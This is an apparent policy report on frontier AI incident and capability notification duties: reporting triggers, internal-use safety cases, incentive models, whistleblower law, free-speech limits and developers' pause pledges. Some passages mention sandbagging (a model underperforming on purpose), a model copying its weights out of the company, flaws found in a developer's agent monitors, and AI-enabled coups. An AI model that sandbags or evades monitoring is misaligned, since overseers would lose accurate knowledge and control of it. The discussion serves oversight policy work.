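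A developer would report each precursor when its own tests first revealed it. The reports would go to government AI safety institutes, which would protect them more strictly as the capability approached the red line and classify them if necessary. An institute could share a report with its counterpart in another country if the counterpart could keep it equally secure.

Pistillo and Stix present this as a way to make an existing promise more specific. In the Frontier AI Safety Commitments of 2024, 16 companies promised to share information with "trusted actors", including their home governments, if they could not publish it. The commitments did not say when they had to share it. Pistillo and Stix found that none of the voluntary frameworks they examined required developers to share, before deployment, what they knew about dangerous capabilities, and that developers' practice varied. OpenAI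 published GPT-4o's system card 86 days after releasing the model.

The ladder would not necessarily overwhelm the institutes. With five developers, four kinds of danger and five steps for each, they would receive at most 100 first-time reports, spread over several years. The ladder's weakness is that models may advance several steps at once. If a developer tests two checkpoints a month apart, the second may have three new abilities, and the first report will then describe the dangerous capability itself.

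Classification would also make it harder to warn the engineers who maintain widely used programs and could fix them, because they usually have no security clearance. The more dangerous the capability, the harder it would be to warn them. An institute would need a way to pass on a short unclassified warning, as the coordinator does in the dual-use scheme.

### When employees start using the model

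Other proposals begin with internal deployment. Stix and colleagues want developers to write a system card before employees start using a highly advanced model. The card, together with other safety documents, would describe the model's capabilities, test results and safeguards. Developers would share it with staff who have passed security checks and with relevant government agencies, but not with the public. They would also agree with governments on emergency plans that a serious incident or a whistleblower could trigger.

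*Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) offers a more exact rule. The paper, written for IAPS, sets out a reporting standard that would satisfy California's, New York's and the EU's rules and in places go beyond them. A developer first asks whether an internal system poses a higher risk than anything the developer has released. The risk can be higher because the system is more capable, has fewer safeguards, or was trained in a way that makes its goals harder to check. Adding one new tool does not meet this test.

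If the system is riskier, the developer asks whether it invalidates the previous safety case. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that using the developer's systems internally is acceptably safe. Delaney and colleagues base the argument on means, motive and opportunity. In an earlier safety case, the developer might have argued that a model lacks the skill to copy its own weights out of the company, shows no inclination to, and would set off an alarm if it tried. If any of these claims becomes less true, the developer should send the regulator an updated case within 14 days. Otherwise a quarterly report is enough, and it can largely repeat the last one.

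The standard covers employees as well as models, since an insider could use a powerful model to do harm. Developers would describe their precautions against insiders in a confidential annex, because a dishonest employee could use a published version to learn which systems to avoid. They could publish a redacted summary of the rest. Delaney and colleagues also ask developers to include the best arguments against their own conclusions.

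This rule about internal use covers cases that a capability trigger misses. For example, a company might give its engineers a version of a public model that no longer refuses any request. The company has discovered no new ability, but the version needs a safety case because it is riskier than the public one. A capability trigger, in turn, covers a model that shows an alarming new skill but stays in testing, possibly for months. The internal-use rule doesn't clearly apply to that model until someone puts it to work.

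Charnock and colleagues base the trigger on whether a model does "privileged tasks", such as AI research, producing training data or maintaining the systems on which the company trains its models. A developer would report whenever its use of these models changed significantly or after 90 days, whichever came first. It would publish a summary and give the details in confidence to a regulator or trusted evaluator.

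Charnock and colleagues would prioritise four kinds of information for developers to report: which worrying behaviours they watch for and how they plan to respond, how far their internal models exceed their public ones, what safeguards they use, and what proportion of changes to the training process a human expert reviews. They go further than Delaney and colleagues because they would require a developer to report a new privileged use, such as letting a model write training data for its successor, even if the developer believed the old safety case covered it.

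### When AI does more of the research

*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), an August plan for federal legislation from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), would require developers to tell the federal government every quarter how much of their research their models are doing. These confidential reports would include figures that an auditor could check and a description of how people oversee the automated work. A developer would have four business days to report a material change. The government would publish only a yearly summary of all the filings.

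*Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported in late October on an ARI framework meant to give the federal government a closer look at how AI is used to develop new models. The disclosure duty would apply to a developer that has trained or begun training a model with at least 10²⁶ operations and has spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. ARI also wants every developer to specify in its safety framework at what point it will notify federal authorities about five kinds of danger, including cyberattacks and loss of control.

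ARI chose this trigger because automated research could make models improve faster than officials can revise safety standards. Governments know little about how much AI research has been automated. In *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development*, a paper for the research institute RAND, Sarma, Steratore and colleagues (2026) found no systematic reporting by developers on the share of research they had automated or on how much of a model's improvement came from AI-generated ideas.

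A study by METR shows what such reports might reveal. METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's confidential research and interviewing its staff. It concluded that since October 2025 the company's models had been improving 1.9 times as fast as before, and that AI might account for about 80% of the acceleration, according to Știrile ProTV's *Inteligența artificială începe să-și accelereze propria dezvoltare*. METR called the 80% figure uncertain. In *Iron Makes Iron*, Ball, who now works at OpenAI, reports that some other researchers complained that Anthropic had removed too much data from the public version for them to judge the result, and some thought that spending on computing power explained the progress. METR said it was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. An authority with the unredacted figures could look into this disagreement, which outsiders can't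 settle.

### Why not wait for the release?

Some AI safety researchers think it would be a mistake to attach new duties to a model's release, even though this would be convenient because developers already write safety documents then. They argue that releases are usually rushed and already complicated. If a release has to wait for a report, managers will press staff to finish the report on time whatever its quality, and safety researchers will drop more useful work to help.

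A duty tied to release also comes too late to address the dangers of theft and internal use that METR described, and it never applies to a model that stays inside the company. It may encourage employees to think a model is harmless until customers have it. Charnock and colleagues add that a report on a released model tends to leave out internal work that did not contribute to that model.

The same researchers do not want to simply move the trigger to internal deployment. That would be better in principle, since the report would come before the risk. But employees want a new model as badly as customers do, so the rush might get worse. It can also be hard to say when internal deployment begins, and companies would resist having to publish facts about unannounced products.

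In one proposal, the preferred option is a report every three months, regardless of what the company has released. No release would depend on the report, so nobody would have to rush it. An additional rule would apply when a company has used an unreleased model internally for some time and that model is much more capable than the public ones. The company could delay publication by a few months to protect its plans.

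Quarterly reports rely on the last model as evidence about the next one. This is reasonable if progress is slow and steady and developers keep a safety margin, with precautions adequate for any model they are likely to train in the next six months. These conditions are harder to meet if METR is right that Anthropic's models are improving 1.9 times as fast as before. A quarterly report would then have to arrive about every seven weeks to cover the same amount of progress, and a six-month margin would have to cover what used to take almost a year.

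The argument about rushing applies much more to long reports than to short notices. An employee can take an hour to write that a model has passed a certain test and that 200 engineers will start using it on Monday. The full analysis can follow in the next quarterly report. Delaney and colleagues, Charnock and colleagues, and ARI all combine regular reports with earlier ones after an important change, which would work better if the early reports were brief.

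Companies may also be less opposed than they once were. On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed mandatory risk assessments before developers train advanced models or deploy them internally, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. Anthropic's competitors may not share this view.

### One model over twenty weeks

A hypothetical example shows how much the choice of trigger matters. In week 0, a developer's tests reveal that a new model can find and exploit unknown flaws in common software. Employees start using the model for coding and AI research in week 2. The developer announces it in week 8, gives it to selected companies in week 9 and releases it to the public in week 20.

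Suppose also that in week −6 an earlier checkpoint could find such flaws but not exploit them, and that the developer sent its last quarterly report in week −3. The next report is due 13 weeks later, in week 10. The table shows how long an authority would have before each kind of deployment if the developer gave notice at the last permitted moment.

| Trigger | Notice due | Before internal deployment (week 2) | Before restricted release (week 9) | Before public release (week 20) |
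|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial ability found | Week −6 | 8 weeks | 15 weeks | 26 weeks |
| Major or dual-use capability found | Week 0 | 2 weeks | 9 weeks | 20 weeks |
| Internal deployment, report required beforehand | Week 2 | No time | 7 weeks | 18 weeks |
| Material change in AI-led research | Four business days into week 2 | Too late | About 6 weeks | About 17 weeks |
| Safety case invalidated by internal use | Week 4 | Too late | 5 weeks | 16 weeks |
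| Announcement | Week 8 | Too late | 1 week | 12 weeks |
| Restricted release | Week 9 | Too late | No time | 11 weeks |
| Quarterly report | Week 10 | Too late | Too late | 10 weeks |
| Public release | Week 20 | Too late | Too late | No time |

Whether these periods are long enough depends on what the authority has to do. If it needs three weeks to test the model, and software makers then need six weeks to repair their programs, a notice in week 0 would let them finish just as the selected companies get access, while a notice in week 4 would mean they finish four weeks after that.

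If the selected companies are the software makers, however, their access in week 9 helps with the repairs, and the date that matters is the public release. Any notice by week 11 would then be early enough, including the quarterly report and a notice triggered by the announcement. But a thief can steal the model's full abilities from week 0, so only the report on the partial ability leaves time to improve security first.

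The quarterly report does badly in this example partly because the discovery falls at an unlucky point in the reporting cycle. If the discovery were equally likely to fall at any point in the 13-week cycle, the next report would arrive six and a half weeks later on average. It would arrive within nine weeks in about 69% of cases and within two weeks in about 15%. A report due the morning after the discovery would probably not mention it.

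Anthropic's employees started using Claude Mythos Preview on 24 February, and the model was announced on 7 April. A notification duty triggered by the announcement would therefore have produced a notice six weeks after internal use began. If that use invalidated Anthropic's earlier safety case, Delaney and colleagues' standard would have required a report to the regulator by 10 March, four weeks before the announcement.

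If the invented developer cancelled both releases and never announced the model, the triggers in weeks 8, 9 and 20 would never fire. The other triggers would still work if the developer recognised what had happened and reported it.

### Vague thresholds and missed abilities

Most of the triggers contain a word such as "major", "significant" or "material", which developers have to interpret. In interviews conducted by the designers of the coordinated disclosure scheme, experts repeatedly complained that the definitions of dangerous capabilities were too vague. Vagueness can lead to too many reports if developers fear punishment for staying silent, or too few if they are unsure whether the law protects them when they report. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that their "significant change" needs a more concrete definition.

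ARI would have developers define their thresholds by test results or a model's behaviour, under government minimum standards. For example, a threshold might be that a model completes a particular simulated attack in half its attempts. Such a threshold is clear, but it can quickly go out of date, and a developer could train a model that narrowly fails the official test. The IAPS standard stays current for longer because it compares models with those already released, so the bar rises with the technology. But it also becomes more lenient over time, since every risky model that a developer releases makes its next internal model look less exceptional.

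The definition of a significant change doesn't have to settle every case if developers also file regular reports. A developer that is unsure whether a change is significant can describe it in the next quarterly report, and the authority can say if it would have preferred to hear sooner. After a year or two, the authority would have real examples to publish as guidance.

Missed abilities are the more serious problem, because a developer can't report what it hasn't found. Even if testers do everything right, a model might underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Delaney and colleagues accept that any argument based on what a model can't do has to allow for this.

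A trigger based on findings also favors careless developers, because those that test most thoroughly will find the most and have the most to report. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, say that policies on automated AI research should avoid systematically disadvantaging more cautious developers. A duty to report discoveries would do so unless the law also required a minimum amount of testing.

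Notification duties triggered by internal deployment or a fixed schedule have an advantage because neither trigger depends on a discovery. A company knows when it gives a model to its engineers, even if it has no idea what the model can do. If the company reported only this and the tests it had not yet run, an authority would still know where to send an evaluator.

Outsiders can find what a developer overlooks. Charnock and colleagues describe how David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring its internal AI agents and discovered several new weaknesses. These were faults in the monitoring, not hidden abilities of a model, but they show that a company can describe its safeguards honestly and still be wrong.

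Charnock and colleagues think developers have little incentive to mislead in their reports, because a written record could embarrass them later. This is too hopeful if nobody can compare the record with the facts. Their stronger point is that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI have each let METR assess their most capable internal models. Outsiders have little reason to trust a report that only the company can check, and this kind of access makes a false report risky for the company.

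### Leaks and empty offices

A report about a powerful model is valuable to thieves, competitors and foreign governments. Charnock and colleagues warn that published figures on computing power could intensify the race between companies if one learned that a rival had moved much of its capacity to internal research. Details of safeguards could help an attacker get around them. Delaney and colleagues add that misbehaving AI systems might read published reports.

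Developers can reduce the harm by sending each recipient only what it needs. The public might learn that a model can find serious flaws in web browsers, the browser makers would get details of the flaws, and the authority would also get the test results. Nobody outside the company needs to know how it trained the model. ARI's confidential filings and the confidential annex in the IAPS standard follow this principle.

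Keeping notices from the public doesn't protect the authority from spies, though. An office that holds every frontier developer's test results and security plans is a more attractive target than any single developer, since a spy who got in could read about all their models at once. That is a good reason to keep notices short. Evaluators can often examine the sensitive material on the developer's premises and take away only their conclusions.

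The authority also needs staff who can understand the notifications it receives. Hatheway (2026) notes in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* that most researchers who could evaluate frontier models work for the companies that build them, and that nearly 70% of new AI PhDs go straight into the private sector. CAISI has relied on voluntary agreements with developers. IFP, a think tank, wants Congress to give CAISI at least $84 million a year and the power to advise senior officials directly.

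ARI thinks the government can keep enough experts to understand the models, but probably not enough to examine every developer continuously. It would let accredited private evaluators do part of the work once there is a healthy market for them, which it says doesn't exist yet. Until then, the number of reports has to stay small. Five developers reporting quarterly would send 20 reports a year, which a modest team could read. Testing the models would take many more people, so the team would have to choose which reports to follow up.

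A badly staffed authority could still be useful if its main task were to pass warnings on. Telling a browser maker that a developer has found flaws in its product takes far less expertise than judging how dangerous the developer's model is. But if nobody opens the notice for a month, the duty may do harm, because the developer can say it warned the government while the browser maker has heard nothing. A law should give the authority a deadline as well, such as three working days to acknowledge a notice and forward any urgent warning in it.

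## Would a duty triggered by announcements make developers say less?

A developer can avoid a duty triggered by announcements by staying silent. Whether it does depends on how much it would gain from the announcement and how burdensome the duty would be.

Suppose a developer finds that its unreleased model has an alarming ability. Announcing it would be worth $5 million in new customers and easier fundraising. Complying with the legal duty, which requires outside tests and a detailed report, would cost $8 million. The table uses these invented figures to show the developer's gain or loss in millions of dollars.

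| What triggers the duty | Developer announces | Developer stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| No duty | +5 | 0 |
| The announcement | 5 − 8 = −3 | 0 |
| The ability itself | 5 − 8 = −3 | −8 |

If the announcement triggers the duty, the developer does best by staying silent, and the public learns less than it would with no law. If the ability triggers the duty instead, the developer owes the $8 million whether or not it announces, so it does better to announce and recover $5 million.

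Some developers would still make announcements if doing so triggered a duty to test. A developer raising money might value the publicity at $20 million and gladly pay for the tests. A warning to the people who maintain hospital software brings in much less money, so warnings would be among the first announcements to disappear, while boasts to investors continued. If the duty applied only to claims about specific abilities, developers could also avoid it by being vague. A company might call its model "very strong at security" and leave out the facts that a maintainer could use.

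The announcements of 2026 don't show how much less developers would say under such a duty. Anthropic publicised Claude Mythos Preview when neither California nor the EU attached a reporting duty to the announcement itself, so it is unclear whether the company would have been as open if announcing had triggered one.

### When hiding the ability pays

A duty triggered by the ability gives developers a reason to hide the ability. If the authorities had a 20% chance of discovering a hidden ability and would fine the developer $30 million, hiding it would cost $6 million on average. Complying would cost $8 million, so a developer that cared only about money would hide the ability. It would comply if the chance of discovery were above about 27%, because the average fine would then be more than $8 million.

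This calculation is for a developer that had no wish to announce the ability. A developer that did want to announce it would also lose the $5 million from the announcement, because it can't publicise an ability it is hiding from the authorities. Hiding would then cost $11 million even with a 20% chance of discovery, and the developer would do better to comply. The duty is therefore harder to enforce against a developer that gains nothing from publicity, perhaps because it wants the model only for its own research.

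Whistleblowers make discovery more likely. If ten employees know about the ability and each has an independent 2% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one reports it is about 18%. If legal protection raised each employee's chance to 5%, the overall chance would rise to about 40%, enough to make hiding unprofitable. The developer could respond by telling fewer people. If only five knew, the chance would fall to about 23%, and hiding would be profitable again.

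California's SB 53 gives some employees strong protection against retaliation for reporting a danger or violation. Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an employee who sues has to show only that the report probably contributed to the retaliation. The developer must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have acted the same way for legitimate reasons. Large developers must also let these employees report concerns anonymously inside the company. Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025) adds that the developer must update the employee monthly on the investigation.

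These protections cover only employees who work on safety risks. Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* objects that this excludes contractors, consultants, outside auditors and many other employees. For employees, the gap is narrower than the criticism suggests, because an older California law protects any employee who reasonably believes they are reporting a violation of the law. An engineer outside the safety team could rely on that law to report a missing risk summary, but perhaps not to report a danger that broke no rule. Excluding contractors is more serious, since a developer may hire them to test its models. An earlier version of the bill protected them, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *SB 53* (2025).

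### Is $1 million enough?

SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million per violation would not deter the developer in the example. Even if discovery were certain, hiding the ability would cost $1 million, compared with $8 million for complying. The maximum was once $10 million, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. That penalty would have deterred the developer only if the chance of discovery were above 80%. Penalties for several violations can add up, but a developer that failed to send four quarterly summaries would face at most $4 million.

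The penalty looks more adequate if the developer only wants to avoid paperwork. Summarising an existing risk assessment might cost $200,000 in staff time. With a 40% chance of discovery, a $1 million fine costs $400,000 on average, so sending the summary is cheaper. The fine is much too small if the developer fears the consequences of reporting, such as pressure from officials or customers to delay a release worth hundreds of millions of dollars. A developer that hid something might also lose its customers' trust or face penalties under other laws, but these consequences are uncertain.

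A legislature could make the fine for concealment proportional to the cost of training the model. SB 1047, the vetoed California bill, would have set penalties this way, but only for models that caused harm or posed an imminent risk to public safety. The maximum was 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training for a first offence and 30% for later ones. For a model that used $300 million of computing power, 10% is the $30 million fine in the example.

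Larger fines might also discourage developers from looking for dangerous abilities. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier et al., 2025) cites research on the Japanese nuclear industry before the Fukushima disaster, which found that the industry's governance encouraged "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge. If a developer never tests for an ability, it has no findings to hide and its employees have none to report. Heavy fines are therefore another reason to require a minimum amount of testing.

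### What an announcement trigger does well

An announcement is public, dated and easy to observe, so nobody has to argue about when the duty began. If the duty depended instead on a developer's own finding that a model had crossed a capability threshold, the developer could postpone that finding. Some announcements would be borderline cases, such as an engineer's remark at a conference, but a law could avoid most of these by covering only what the company publishes and what its senior executives say in public.

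A duty triggered by announcements could also expose exaggeration. A duty triggered by abilities doesn't apply to a developer that claims an ability its model lacks, but one triggered by the claim could require the developer to give an authority its supporting evidence within, say, ten days. A developer that was bluffing would have to withdraw the claim or invent the evidence. An honest developer already has the test results and might spend $500,000 on putting them in order, so an announcement worth $5 million would still be worthwhile.

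The two triggers can work together if having the ability triggers the expensive duty and announcing it triggers only the request for evidence. The developer in the example would then owe $8 million whether or not it announced the ability, and would still gain $4.5 million by announcing it.

American securities law already regulates what companies say without requiring them to say everything. The Securities and Exchange Commission's Rule 10b-5 forbids false statements of important facts in connection with buying or selling securities, as well as half-truths, which mislead by leaving something out. In *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), the Supreme Court held that a company does not violate the rule's ban on misleading statements by saying nothing. A developer may therefore keep quiet about an unreleased model. But if it tells investors that the model found 1,000 software flaws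 by itself when engineers found half of them, it may have to defend that claim in court.

Companies continue to talk to investors despite this risk, which suggests that a duty to be accurate need not silence developers. But only people who bought or sold a company's securities can sue under Rule 10b-5, so a hospital that spent money preparing for an attack by a model that never worked would have no claim. Courts also tend to dismiss claims based on vague boasts, and the evidence may come out only after years of litigation.

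SB 53's ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk is closer to what the hospital needs, because it isn't limited to investors. But it doesn't require the developer to produce its evidence, and SB 53's penalty clause imposes no fine on a smaller frontier developer that breaks the ban.

### Free speech and compelled disclosure

The First Amendment limits the US government's power to make companies speak as well as its power to silence them. *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) describes three standards that courts apply to compelled disclosure, including strict and intermediate scrutiny. Under strict scrutiny, the government must show that the law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, and laws rarely survive. Intermediate scrutiny, which applies to commercial speech such as advertising, requires the law to directly advance a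 substantial government interest without going further than necessary.

The most lenient standard comes from *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), which concerned a lawyer who advertised that clients would owe no fees if they lost. The Supreme Court let Ohio require him to add that they might still owe court costs. Under *Zauderer*, the government may require commercial disclosures that are factual and uncontroversial if they reasonably serve its interest and are not unduly burdensome.

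*NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018) made this standard harder to rely on. California had required pregnancy centres that opposed abortion to give information about services that included abortion, and the Supreme Court held that *Zauderer* did not apply because abortion is a controversial topic. Companies now argue that a topic can be too controversial for *Zauderer* even if the required statement is factual.

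In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the company that runs the social network X challenged a California law that made social media companies report on how they moderate content. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, blocked the law. The judges suggested that California could require companies to publish their existing policies. But the law also made companies address contested categories such as hate speech and misinformation, so the court treated the reports as noncommercial speech and applied strict scrutiny. Sokhansanj and Arnold advise legislators to require facts rather than judgments and to connect disclosures to a company's products.

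A Ninth Circuit ruling of 9 November 2026 on two California climate laws made a similar distinction. Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026) reports that the court let the state require companies to disclose emissions from their own operations and the energy they buy. The court found that requiring them to disclose the emissions of suppliers and customers, or to publish reports on climate-related financial risk, was probably unconstitutional. The risk reports would have made companies predict uncertain events and express value judgments on a politically contested subject.

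The statement "our model completed a simulated attack in three of ten attempts" resembles a company's report on its own emissions, while "our model is unlikely to cause a catastrophe" is closer to a climate-risk report. SB 53's public transparency reports contain both kinds of statement, because large developers must summarise their risk assessments as well as the results. One advantage of SB 53 over the climate-risk law is that developers assess risk under frameworks they write themselves, although the state specifies which subjects the frameworks must cover.

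Elon Musk's company xAI is suing to block California's AB 2013, which requires developers to publish summaries of the data they used to train publicly available AI systems. In March 2026 a district judge refused to suspend the law. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) explains that the judge considered the summaries commercial speech because they help people choose between models on the market. He applied intermediate scrutiny instead of *Zauderer* and warned that xAI might still win later.

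xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit. At a hearing on 18 November, the judges seemed sceptical of its arguments, according to Atkins (2026), in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*. They had not published a decision by 28 November, reports Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*. A broad ruling for xAI could endanger SB 53 and the similar laws in New York and Illinois, according to Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws*.

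The district judge's reasoning is harder to apply to an unreleased model, because nobody is choosing whether to buy it. A state could argue that investors need the information, as California did for emissions. But the judges in the climate case split two to one on this point. According to National Law Review's *Ninth Circuit Limits California Climate Disclosure Laws* (2026), the dissenting judge thought that a disclosure does not become commercial speech merely because investors might find it useful.

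An announcement trigger would help the state with this problem. A developer that publicises an unreleased model to attract customers has arguably started to advertise, and *Zauderer* concerned a required disclosure in an advertisement. The exception for true threats would not help the state, since these announcements threaten nobody. But the state would also be burdening speech. If the burden outweighed the value of the announcement, the developer could argue in court that the law had deterred it from speaking and was therefore unduly burdensome. A short request for evidence would be much easier to defend.

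The state would also need proof that a problem exists. In the climate case, California argued that its laws prevented misleading speech, but the court found no evidence that companies routinely misled people when they discussed climate change. A legislature that wants to stop developers from exaggerating should therefore collect examples first.

### Telling an official instead of the public

A requirement to give confidential notice is easier to defend in court than a requirement to make a public statement. In the Ninth Circuit's *Pharm. Research & Mfrs. of Am. v. Stolfi* (2025), drug companies challenged an Oregon law that makes them report information about certain prescription drugs to a state agency. The court overturned a ruling that had favoured the companies. Part of the Appeal's *What you don't know can hurt you* explains that in the Ninth Circuit, a duty to report to the government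 faces strict scrutiny only if it requires a political or ideological statement.

Oregon's reports are not confidential, however. PhRMA (2026), the drug companies' association, complained in a petition to the Supreme Court that the agency publishes them, sometimes including trade secrets. If Oregon can require reports that it then publishes, a state should find it easier to defend a confidential notice to officials, because the developer doesn't have to tell its customers anything and its trade secrets keep most of their value. The Ninth Circuit's decisions don't bind the federal appeals court that covers New York, which could take a different view of that state's law.

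Under an earlier draft of California's SB 53, developers' assessments of the risk from internal use would have been public. Legislators replaced this with confidential summaries to answer the bill's opponents. The change also made the requirement easier to defend under the First Amendment.

### Does proof that something is possible help others copy it?

When a developer announces what a model can do, rivals learn about it as well as defenders. Suppose a rival could try to build the same ability for $10 million and would gain $30 million if it worked. If the rival sees only a 25% chance of success, it expects to gain only $7.5 million and doesn't try. A convincing demonstration that the ability is achievable would make the project worth attempting. But a rival that already put the chance at 60% would expect to gain $18 million and would try without the demonstration. Disclosure therefore encourages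 imitation most when rivals had thought the ability was unlikely to be achievable.

Silence can also reveal an ability. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British scientists had stopped publishing research on nuclear fission. He concluded that they were working on a bomb and wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet programme. If a developer usually announces its progress but stops reporting on one subject, its competitors might draw a similar conclusion.

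The more a disclosure reveals, the more useful it is to imitators. After testing Mythos Preview, Cloudflare's security chief wrote that the model could combine minor flaws into one severe exploit, according to Gizmodo's *Anthropic Is Loosening the Secrecy Around Claude Mythos*. This gave maintainers a new reason to fix small flaws they had put off. Rivals learned of a skill to aim for, but not how Anthropic had trained it. Several developers were already working on models that find flaws, so the defenders probably gained more. But confidential notice makes more sense for an unexpected shortcut to making a pathogen, because few members of the public could use that information to protect themselves and one good idea might be enough for an imitator.

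Secrecy has its own dangers. Gizmodo also reports that Anthropic's partners had signed agreements not to share what they found using Mythos Preview. Representative Josh Gottheimer objected that no contract should prevent an organisation from warning others about urgent cyber risks. Anthropic said the partners themselves had asked for confidentiality, and it loosened the terms in May 2026.

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), a report for the research organisation Forethought, describes a graver danger, in which a few executives or officials might gain exclusive access to AI that surpasses the best human experts at weapons design, strategy, persuasion and hacking. They could demand sole access in the name of security, then use the AI to take over a country. The AI might, for example, design autonomous weapons without human engineers who could raise the alarm. Davidson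 and colleagues want developers to share information about their models' capabilities and their own use of computing power, and to give several independent groups access to the models.

Davidson and colleagues were writing about AI far more capable than the systems of April 2025, and their argument is a forecast, since nobody has carried out such a coup. But they identify a drawback of secrecy that is easy to miss when the main worry is imitation. A small group will find it harder to keep an ability to itself if the public knows the ability exists, and the developer can tell the public while still protecting the weights and training methods. Davidson and colleagues recommend both strong information security and more transparency.

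Their argument also affects who should receive a confidential notice. Notifying a single official does little good if that official might misuse the model. Davidson and colleagues want both the executive and the legislature to have enough technical expertise to oversee AI projects, and a notification law could require developers to inform both. Informing both branches would matter more as AI took over research, because fewer employees would know enough to blow the whistle. If only two people knew about a dangerous ability and each had a 5% chance of reporting it, the chance that either would report it would be less than 10%.

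## When is a limit justified before release, and who may impose it?

A developer can keep working after it sends a notice, but a limit stops the work. If the limit turns out to be a mistake, the developer can't get the lost weeks back.

Suppose a new ability might lead to $1 billion of damage. Notifying an authority costs the developer $100,000, and halting work on the model for 30 days costs $30 million. If either measure alone would prevent all the damage, the notice is worth its cost when the chance of damage is above 0.01%, and the halt when it is above 3%. But officials who can require both should count only the damage the halt would prevent beyond what the notice prevents. If the notice already lets software makers prevent two thirds of the damage, the halt can prevent only the remaining third, so it is worth its cost only when the chance of damage is above 9%.

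These figures cover only the developer and the victims. A halt also delays people who would have used the model to repair software, and it may help a less careful competitor. It gives officials more power than a notice does, because they can ask for something in return for letting the model continue. The Commerce Department, for instance, lifted its controls on Fable 5 after Anthropic agreed to security commitments.

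### Limits that developers set for themselves

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two capability thresholds for each danger it covers. When a model reaches the lower one, High, OpenAI must secure it during development and have safeguards against severe harm in place before releasing it. When a model reaches Critical, OpenAI must also have safeguards during development, even if it does not plan to release the model. The framework requires OpenAI to "halt further development" until it has specified those safeguards.

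OpenAI tracks a danger closely only if it meets five criteria. A model must plausibly be able to cause the harm, and OpenAI must be able to measure the ability involved. The harm must be severe, which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It must also be something people could not have caused with the tools of 2021. Finally, it must strike immediately or be impossible to remedy. This threshold for severity is much higher than California's. An attack on a power grid that killed 300 people could be catastrophic under California's law and still fall short of OpenAI's definition.

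In August 2026, OpenAI paused only the internal work on Astra that fell short of new security controls, which included isolated test environments, restricted network access and stronger encryption of the weights. Axios described this as slowing development. That is less than a halt, but OpenAI can reconcile it with the framework because it had not yet found that Astra was at the Critical level. The framework's halt also lasts only until the company has specified adequate safeguards, so the company can shorten it by specifying them quickly.

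OpenAI had also paused some frontier training, including some of Astra's, for two weeks after the Hugging Face breach. It held back certain larger runs of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good results, for longer. It restarted the large run on 28 August, once new security requirements were in place, but was still holding back some smaller experiments on 1 September.

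The company also expanded its monitoring. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*, the new system should raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power required. If computing power is the bottleneck, a job that used to take five weeks now takes six. This burden is ongoing, but the work can continue, so requiring a company to monitor a model is often a reasonable alternative to requiring it to stop training the model.

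OpenAI also decides for itself whether a model has crossed a threshold. Its leaders can reject the recommendations of an internal Safety Advisory Group, subject to oversight by a board committee. In August the company was already rewriting the framework, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*.

### Anthropic's weaker promise

*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (METR, December 2025) compared the published policies of 12 developers. Eight, including those of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, set conditions for halting development. Meta, for example, promised to stop developing a model that reached its critical threshold if the company could not reduce the risk. METR found no such condition in the policies of xAI, Amazon, Cohere or Naver.

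Anthropic had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. It weakened that pledge in a policy that took effect on 24 February 2026. Under the new policy, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, as Semafor reported that month in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

A serious argument for this change is that if a careful developer stops and its rivals don't, the most capable models will soon come from the companies that worry least about safety. But a promise to pause only when ahead fails when the race is close. If two developers are level and neither can make its models safe, neither has to pause, although both might prefer a joint pause to continuing.

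In *People must remain in control of the future*, OpenAI complains that it makes major safety decisions without knowing whether other developers follow comparable standards. It paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September "at a real competitive cost". OpenAI wants shared standards that would require developers to demonstrate adequate safeguards before moving past each capability threshold.

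OpenAI proposes to base the thresholds partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, and partly on other evaluations. Perplexity is easier to measure than the ability to attack a power grid, but it is a less direct indicator of danger, since two models that predict text equally well may differ greatly in what they can do to a computer network. The first threshold would focus on whether people can still monitor the model.

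Anthropic has delayed work despite its weaker promise. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said on 30 November that the company had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, according to Common Dreams. So companies sometimes delay work when no outsider makes them. But they choose when and for how long, and a company under more financial pressure might choose differently.

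### An executive order that relies on consent

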